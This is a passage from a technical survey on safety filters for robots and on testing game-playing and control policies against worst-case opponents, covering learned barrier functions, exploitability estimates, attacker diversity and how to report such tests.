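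Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) replaced the grid with neural networks in *ISAACS*. One network controls the robot, another chooses the most harmful disturbances it can find, and a third estimates $V$ from their simulated games. The method also ranks saved versions of the first two networks by having them play each other. Hsu and colleagues tested it on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compare the learned safety policy with the numerical optimum.

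The players' policies can cycle during training without converging, as in the $xy$ game in the section on self-play. To address this, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes the disturbance learn faster than the controller, so that it stays close to a best response. It also trains the network that estimates $V$ to account for how both players will react when its estimates change. Training that starts near a suitable solution then converges to one that neither player can improve with a small change. A completely different disturbance could still do much more harm.

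Oh and colleagues learn a barrier function that estimates the value of each combination of state, action and disturbance, so the filter needs no equations of motion. But it does need the most harmful disturbance for every action it evaluates, and searching for this at every step would take too long. They therefore train a disturbance network against a wide range of controllers and have the filter use its output.

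In tests of the filter on the simulated four-legged robot, an opponent could push or pull anywhere on the robot's body with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot failed if a corner of its body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, it stayed safe in 16 percent of 50 trials. A filter that waited until the last moment raised this to 38 percent, and the barrier function raised it to 100 percent. The last-moment filter also kept switching between the task and the rescue action, so the robot hardly moved forward.

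If the learned values were exact, both filters would be safe. They differ so much because a last-moment filter has no room for errors in those values, while a barrier function leaves a margin. Fifty safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. Oh and colleagues also tested all three versions against the same disturbance network and didn't train a new one against the finished robot with its barrier function. This is good evidence that the barrier function works better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show how the robot would do against its worst-case opponent.

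### What learning loses

A learned value function is an approximation. If the true value of a state is −0.1 but the network estimates 0.2, the filter lets the agent enter a state from which its opponent can force a failure. Random disturbances may rarely lead there, but an opponent trained against the filter is rewarded for finding such errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore warns that a network trained on exact solutions doesn't automatically inherit their guarantees, and that collision-free runs can't replace a certificate.

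Engineers can try to recover a guarantee before deployment. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states where the learned certificate fails and trains on them before a final verification. *From Global to Local* (2026) simulates a single path and bounds how far the real one could stray from it. If the real path is at most $\Delta_t$ away at time $t$, and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the real margin is at least

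$$g(\bar s_t)-L\,\Delta_t$$

where $\bar s_t$ is the simulated state. This gives a lower bound on the value for every start near the simulated one, with a stated probability.

The system can also check each action during operation. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac treat their learned rescue policy as untrusted. According to Hsu and colleagues' poster on the method, the filter simulates the rescue policy taking over after each proposed action and computes a region around the simulated path that contains every state the disturbances could cause. It accepts the action only if this region contains no collision. Li, Hu and colleagues use a similar check based on the worst path that any allowed disturbance could produce. With such a check, a badly trained rescue policy makes the filter more cautious but not less safe.

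These regions grow quickly when the opponent can manoeuvre. A car that may accelerate or brake at 3 m/s² could be 1.5 metres from its predicted position after one second and 37.5 metres after five. Besides a correct calculation, the filter needs recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are physically possible, and a fallback in case the computation fails (*Physical AI*, 2026).

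### Safety to Competence

An agent that always stays safe may still be easy to beat. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu and colleagues ask whether safety filters make a competitive robot more exploitable. They study games in which a robot that violates its safety rules loses immediately. If two robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other is at fault. A robot must therefore be ready to stop if its opponent moves into its path.

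Their theorem assumes that both players have perfect filters and start in states where both can stay safe. If two policies are in equilibrium in the game with filters, the actions that the filters execute are also in equilibrium in the original game, provided that both players keep to safe actions.

To prove this, suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter doesn't change safe actions, so the player could switch to the same policy in the filtered game and gain just as much. But the two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, so neither player can gain by switching there. Therefore, no such policy exists.

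An earlier paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), proved a similar result for a single agent. An agent that learns the best policy behind a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

#### What if the opponent doesn't stay safe?

The restriction to safe actions matters because an opponent may be willing to take risks. For example, an opponent might be able to either walk towards the line or make a dash that ends in a fall if the robot guards against it.

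| | Opponent walks | Opponent dashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot guards** | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot advances** | 0.5 | −1 |

An opponent that takes only safe actions never dashes, so the robot's equilibrium policy is to advance, and no safe opponent can exploit that policy. An opponent willing to risk a fall dashes and beats it every time. If dashing is allowed, the robot should guard 60 percent of the time, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.2.

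The robot's filter keeps it safe against every action the opponent can take, so only its competitive guarantee depends on how the opponent behaves. The restriction on the opponent's behavior is fairly mild in this game because an opponent that falls or causes a collision loses the match. It would matter more against an opponent willing to be disqualified to damage the robot.

#### The touchdown game

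Wu and colleagues tested the idea with two simulated four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. They first trained a safety filter with MAGICS and a learned barrier function, then trained the task policies by self-play with the filter on. In about a third of the simulations, the opponents came from a pool of earlier versions of the policies.

They compared this method, Safety to Competence, with four common ways of training for safety and performance together. Early termination ends a training game after a violation, and a reward penalty subtracts points for violations. Constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian method are meant to keep the expected number of violations within a budget, and the Lagrangian method does this by adjusting a penalty. They also tested each of the four with the safety filter added only after training, for a total of eight baselines. The results are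 percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Win rate | Games without a violation | Win rate with filter | Games without a violation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | – | – | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 89.2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 84.3 |
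| Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 44.6 | 91.5 |

Adding a filter after training made every baseline safer but hardly changed how often it won. Wu and colleagues found that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter corrected. A policy that trains with the filter learns to avoid such corrections. The comparison supports this explanation well, because the filtered baselines used the same filter as Safety to Competence and were nearly as safe, but won far fewer games.

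The robot still broke a safety rule in one game out of ten, so its filter was far from perfect and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much an imperfect filter weakens the equilibrium result.

They also estimated exploitability from the results of the strongest opponent among the nine methods. Against Safety to Competence, that opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11 percent of games, compared with 54 to 75 percent against the baselines. The opponents included policies without filters, so the test was not limited to safe players, as the theorem is. But none of them had trained specifically to beat the finished policy, so 11 percent is only a lower bound on its exploitability.

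#### Against a human

In the hardware tests, one side attacked a target line and the other defended it until time ran out. A robot played against a person, using each of the five unfiltered-baseline and Safety to Competence policies for ten rounds in each role.

| Training method | Attacking: reached the line | Attacking: no violation | Defending: held until time ran out | Defending: no violation |
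|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Safety to Competence succeeded most often in both roles, but it beat early termination by only two rounds out of ten in attack and one in defence, which could easily be chance. The person also reached the highest average peak speeds against it, 2.14 and 2.40 m/s, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that it faced the hardest test. The defender trained with constrained policy optimisation never violated a rule, but it mostly walked about the field without challenging the attacker and never held the line.

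### Is worst-case design too cautious?

Ganai and colleagues warn that preparing for the worst disturbance can make a system too conservative, and they want methods that account for probabilities. The theorems on perfect filters partly address this concern. A perfect filter removes only actions after which the worst opponent could force a failure, so a designer who accepts no failures loses nothing by using one.

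The single-agent experiments support this. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive to a goal among pillars, or to follow a circle as fast as possible without leaving a square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to rest. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of methods without a filter. On the circle, it also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes. A filter that relied on learned values alone allowed some violations.

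The car had no opponent and was always safe at a standstill, both of which make the filter's job much easier. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that sudden braking can spill a hot drink and that freezing can make a robot lose its balance. On a road, a stationary car is safe only if other drivers avoid it.

A filter can still reduce performance if it protects only part of the largest safe set, as the hand-designed pendulum filter did. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that designers often have to trade performance against caution near physical limits. The other source of unnecessary caution is the set of opponents the designer assumes. Even a perfect filter keeps a car 65 metres back if its designer assumes that the car ahead can stop instantly. Disagreements about whether a filter is too cautious are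 therefore often about what opponents can do rather than about filtering.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) study a robot that predicts the results of its actions from camera images. They use data to calibrate the set of possible disturbances to cover plausible outcomes and leave out impossible ones. In tests with a real robot arm, the method reduced the failure rate in safety filtering from 44 to 13 percent. It suits uncertainty such as how much oil is on a spatula, but is less suitable against an opponent, who may deliberately choose something absent from the recorded data.

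A robot could also start cautiously and relax as it learns how another agent behaves. *Safety with Agency* (2025) reports that methods that adapt their assumptions about people like this often have higher failure rates. An opponent could behave harmlessly until the robot relaxes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Deception Game* by including the robot's learning process in the safety game, so that the worst case covers both where an opponent might move and what it might lead the robot to believe.

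## How should a policy be tested against worst-case opponents?

When no proof limits how much a policy can lose, the evidence about its worst case comes from attacking it. A successful attack shows that the policy can lose at least as much as it lost in that attack. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the policy may be robust or the attacker may be weak.

### Approximate best response

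Timbers and colleagues developed a general way to measure exploitability. They freeze the victim, train an opponent against it, and use that opponent in place of the exact best response. The opponent searches ahead much as the KataGo adversary does. In poker, it also has to infer the victim's cards, so it samples possible hands and gives more weight to those that fit the victim's bets.

The trained opponent may be weaker than the exact best response, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound still holds if the attacker has only a rough copy of the victim's policy or if training goes badly, but it will be lower.

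An attack can win much less than a perfect exploiter would. In limit poker, where bet sizes are fixed, a perfect exploiter would beat a player who acts at random by 8.8 big blinds per hand, added over both seats. The trained opponent won 7.96. Local best response, an older attack, won only 5.69 using a shallow search and a simple rule of thumb for the value of a hand.

The trained opponent also won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit poker. Against the original Slumbot, local best response won only 0.52 big blinds per hand when it could only fold or call, and 0.76 when it could also choose among 56 bets. But it won about 4 when it could bet only from the third betting round onwards. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Even a general method that has done well in many tests can therefore miss most of the losses that a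 simple attack can cause with the right restriction.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, each searching 800 positions per move. One program beat the other in 77 percent of their games. The trained opponent won about 40 percent of its games against the stronger program and 20 percent against the weaker one, and Timbers and colleagues conclude that the stronger program is more exploitable. These win rates can't establish that, because a copy of either program would win half its games against the original. An opponent that wins 20 or 40 percent therefore does worse than an attack that requires no training.

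They then trained the opponent in stages, first against a program that searched one position per move and eventually against one that searched 800. The estimate rose to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing a 90 percent win rate against the program without search and 65 percent at 800 visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 65 percent win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.3. The true value may be higher because the attacker's search modelled the victim as playing without search.

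Each of these experiments used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips. A team with only enough computing power for the first attempt would have seen its attacker lose most games, and might have concluded that the program was robust.

### Weak attackers flatter a policy

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, published in September 2026, examined how much the choice of attacker matters. It trained 2,328 attackers against each of its simulated walking and running robots, using 6 to 14 times as many attacker configurations as earlier work. The attackers made small changes to what the robot observed, and were trained with three methods. Robust SARSA learns to estimate the robot's future reward and uses the estimate to choose harmful changes. SA-RL and PA-AD train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning.

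The table shows the average reward of two defended robots, first in normal conditions and then against the most damaging attacker from each method.

| Robot and defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |

Testing with many attackers doesn't make up for using only one kind. On the walking robot, a tester who used only SA-RL would have trained 600 attackers and found a loss of 19 percent, while one who used Robust SARSA would have found a loss of 72 percent with 432 attackers. On the running robot, however, SA-RL was the most damaging of the three methods.

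An attack's most effective settings also depend on the defence. The study listed the most damaging 5 percent of PA-AD's 432 settings for each of six defences, and the lists had little in common. A new policy may therefore look more robust than it is if testers attack it with settings tuned on an old one.

The average result over attackers is also a poor summary. Suppose policy X earns 3,000 against 97 attackers and nothing against the other three, while policy Y earns 2,800 against all 100. X has the higher average, 2,910, but any attacker who finds one of the three bad cases can reduce its earnings to zero. The study therefore recommends reporting both the minimum and the average over the most damaging few percent of attackers. Over the worst 5 percent, X averages 1,200 and Y averages 2,800.

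The published scores may still make the defences look somewhat more robust than they are. For each defence, the study chose the training settings that did best against the full set of attackers, then reported results against those same attackers. New attackers might do more damage.

None of these attackers acted in the shared world, so the study doesn't show how much reward a robot would lose to an opponent that blocks or trips it, or whether the best settings for training such an opponent vary from one victim to the next. The underlying problem still applies, because training an adversarial policy can also go badly. Peng and colleagues trained bystander cars to disrupt a driving policy on a simulated motorway. The cars reduced the policy's success by about 25 percent when trained with an older reward design and 90 percent when trained with the team's own. At a junction, the reductions were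 30 and 45 percent. Both reward designs were tested against the same victims.

Compute limits how far testers can copy the 2026 study. Testing six defences on one kind of robot took about 8,300 hours of processor time, which is manageable. In the nine-round Go experiment, an average attack took 568 V100-days, so 2,328 such attacks would take about 1.3 million V100-days, dozens of times the compute used to train KataGo. For large systems, testers have to choose a few attacks carefully and make each one strong.

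### Searching for different kinds of failure

An attacker trained only to win gets no reward for finding a second weakness once it has found one. In the nine-round Go experiment, the defenders had to patch one variant of the ring attack after another. Quality-diversity methods instead search for many different attacks at once. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes MAP-Elites, a leading quality-diversity method.

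To test a self-driving car with MAP-Elites, a tester might sort scenarios into a grid of 20 cells, using five bands for the other car's speed and four for the direction it comes from. Each cell stores the most dangerous scenario found for that combination. The program repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly and runs it. It keeps the new scenario if the matching cell is empty or holds a less dangerous one. The resulting grid shows where the car fails. MADRID, one of the systems that Anne and colleagues survey, used MAP-Elites to find situations that a trained football-playing agent handled badly.

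The map depends on which features the tester picks. Before 2022, someone testing a Go program might have sorted games by opening or length, but probably not by whether the program's stones formed a ring. The search could still have found the ring attack, but nothing would have guided it there. Finding no failure in a cell is also weak evidence that none exists, since a longer search might find one.

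Scenarios that look different may also exploit the same weakness. Anne and colleagues address this in games where both sides evolve. Each candidate plays all the opponents from the previous round, and the method ranks those opponents by how well the candidate does against them. Candidates with similar rankings count as similar, however differently they move. In Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a pursuit game, using these tournaments to help select candidates produced stronger and more varied strategies than selecting them by their movements.

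### The most likely path to failure

Some failures matter more than others because they are more likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. The tester needs a model that gives the probability $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ of each disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, in state $s_t$. The search then solves

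$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the system failing}$$

A reinforcement learning agent can search for a policy's most likely failure by choosing the disturbances. It receives the log-probability of each disturbance as a reward, and a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure.

For example, suppose wind pushes a drone sideways once a second for four seconds, and the drone hits a wall if the pushes add up to six metres. Each push is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre. Ignoring a shared constant, a single push of six metres with no other movement has a log-likelihood of $-6^2/2=-18$, while four pushes of 1.5 metres have a log-likelihood of $4\times(-1.5^2/2)=-4.5$. The steady drift is therefore about 730,000 times as likely as the single gust ($e^{13.5}$), so engineers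 should fix it first.

This helps when failures are too rare for random testing, as with the early ACAS Xu networks. But a hostile opponent doesn't draw its actions from a probability model. A model of ordinary Go players would give the ring attack a probability of almost zero, so the search would find more ordinary ways of losing instead. In a test against opponents, the probability term should cover only what the opponent can't control, such as wind and sensor noise, and only the threat model should limit the opponent's actions.

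### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In traffic, an attacker can often cause a crash that has nothing to do with the quality of the driving policy. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 30 metres per second, and another car moves into its lane at a constant 20. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², it needs

$$\frac{(30-20)^2}{2\times 8}=6.25\text{ metres}$$

to avoid hitting the other car, even if it reacts instantly. With a reaction time of half a second it needs 11.25. If the other car cuts in five metres ahead, no amount of braking prevents a crash. If it cuts in 20 metres ahead, a crash is the policy's fault. An attacker that earns a reward for every crash will soon learn to cut in at five metres, and the tester will learn nothing about the policy.

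A simple remedy is to put a competent reference driver in the same situation and count only the crashes that this driver avoids. The reference driver has to be good, because a poor one would also crash when a crash was avoidable, and the test would miss those failures. The hostile car also has to react to the reference driver instead of repeating its recorded moves. The safety game from the previous section gives a stricter test. If the car starts in a state from which it could stay safe whatever its opponent does, any later crash was avoidable. Outside those states, the opponent could have forced a crash, so the crash alone doesn't show that the policy made a mistake.

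Excluding crashes for which the opponent is to blame, as the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would suggest, is a poor substitute. A driver who rams another car is always to blame, so this would exclude many of the attacks the test is supposed to find.

Testing a reference driver on Peng and colleagues' motorway could show how much of the fall in success came from bad driving and how much from situations no driver could handle. They also found that attacks become more effective with more hostile agents, so a result for "adversarial traffic" means little without the number of hostile cars.

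### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of all encounters. The chance that it survives $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
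|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

Passing 1,000 trials does not show that a policy would pass another 1,000, so an opponent who can try as often as the tester did may still succeed. If the policy's failure rate is 0.3 percent, for example, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 encounters is 95 percent.

The bigger problem is that the bound covers only opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one player in 10,000 knows a trick that always beats a game-playing program. A test against 1,000 random players has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The bound of 0.3 percent is still correct, since random players win only 0.01 percent of the time. But once somebody publishes the trick, anyone can use it to beat the same program every time.

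The trials also have to be independent. If ten attackers play 100 games each and never win, this is good evidence about those ten but weak evidence about an eleventh. Because the sample is only ten attackers, up to 26 percent of attackers of the same kind might succeed. Likewise, if 20 training runs of an attack all fail, each new run might still have a 14 percent chance of success, and a determined attacker can start another 20.

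Testers who pick the most damaging of many attackers tend to overestimate its damage, because it may have been partly lucky. They can correct this by choosing the attacker in one set of games and measuring its damage in another.

### Evidence from public play

Opening a policy to the public lets thousands of people look for weaknesses, and some of these people may be more inventive than a training algorithm. Repeated losses to the same player matter more than scattered losses, which may be luck, because a player who keeps winning has probably found a strategy that others could copy.

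OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players for the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days to see whether people could consistently exploit it. According to OpenAI's paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had really begun. It won 99.0 percent of the other 4,117.

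Only 29 teams won any games, and their 42 wins were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off learning, so a method that worked once would have kept working. The article suggests that two teams had found a winning strategy, though it mistakes the 42 wins for 42 winning teams. The team with ten wins may have found a weakness or may just have been very good. Either way, its results are better evidence about the worst case than those of the other 3,192 teams.

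Most people had little chance to learn. The average team played only 2.3 games, and GamesBeat reports that players spent two and a half hours on average. OpenAI's first team beat 99 percent of human challengers, but a second team, which OpenAI trained from scratch by the same method later that year, won more than 98 percent of its games against the first. The second team was a stronger player, not an adversary trained to exploit the first.

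Straka and colleagues tested the 2026 Generals.io agent for longer, keeping one frozen version on the game's public ladder from 8 April to 8 June. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts. None of the 24 opponents who played it at least ten times won a majority of their games, and the most successful won 9 of 21. Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated human players, had by far the most practice against it and won 65 of 249 games.

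The two highest-rated players played the same version of the agent another 15 times by 20 September and won only three, so they don't seem to have been learning how to beat it. Nobody seems to have found a reliable way to win, which makes this better evidence than four days of Dota 2. However, the ladder's matchmaking chose the opponents, so players couldn't face the agent whenever they wanted to test an idea, and they were playing for rank rather than looking for flaws. The published results don't include games against a policy trained to beat this agent.

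Ordinary play can miss a policy's weaknesses. People had been able to play KataGo since 2019, but a trained adversary revealed the ring attack only in 2022.

### A reporting standard

Wang and colleagues report an adversary's win rate along with its training and playing time, and the 2026 robot study reports the number of attackers and the worst results. The table combines these practices with this section's other requirements. Its last column describes a hypothetical test of a driving policy.

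| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, with its search, filters and defences, and whether it keeps learning | Version 3.1 with its safety filter, frozen |
| Threat model | What attackers can do and observe, and how many act together | Two cars with normal limits on speed, steering and braking |
| Access | Whether attackers can run the system, read its weights or only watch it | Unlimited runs, no weights |
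| Compute | Cost of training the attackers and of each decision they make, compared with the victim's | 15 percent of the policy's training compute in total, equal compute per decision |
| Number of attackers | Every method, setting and random seed tried, including failures | Two methods, 20 settings each, three seeds: 120 attackers |
| Retraining | Whether the attackers trained against the final system | All 120 trained against version 3.1 with its filter on |
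| Damage | Result of the worst attacker in new trials, average over the worst few percent, and result with ordinary opponents | Avoidable crashes in 38 of 1,000 runs with the worst attacker, 21 per 1,000 on average over the worst six, and 1 per 1,000 in ordinary traffic |

A developer who adds a defence and repeats the old attacks without retraining the adversary learns only whether those attacks still work. Retraining is easy to skip because it comes last and takes the most resources.

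The example shows that two hostile cars can cause this policy to have an avoidable crash in at least about 3 percent of runs, allowing for chance. If all 120 attackers had failed, the developers could report that 120 attackers with this access and compute had failed, but they could not infer a failure rate for hostile drivers in general.
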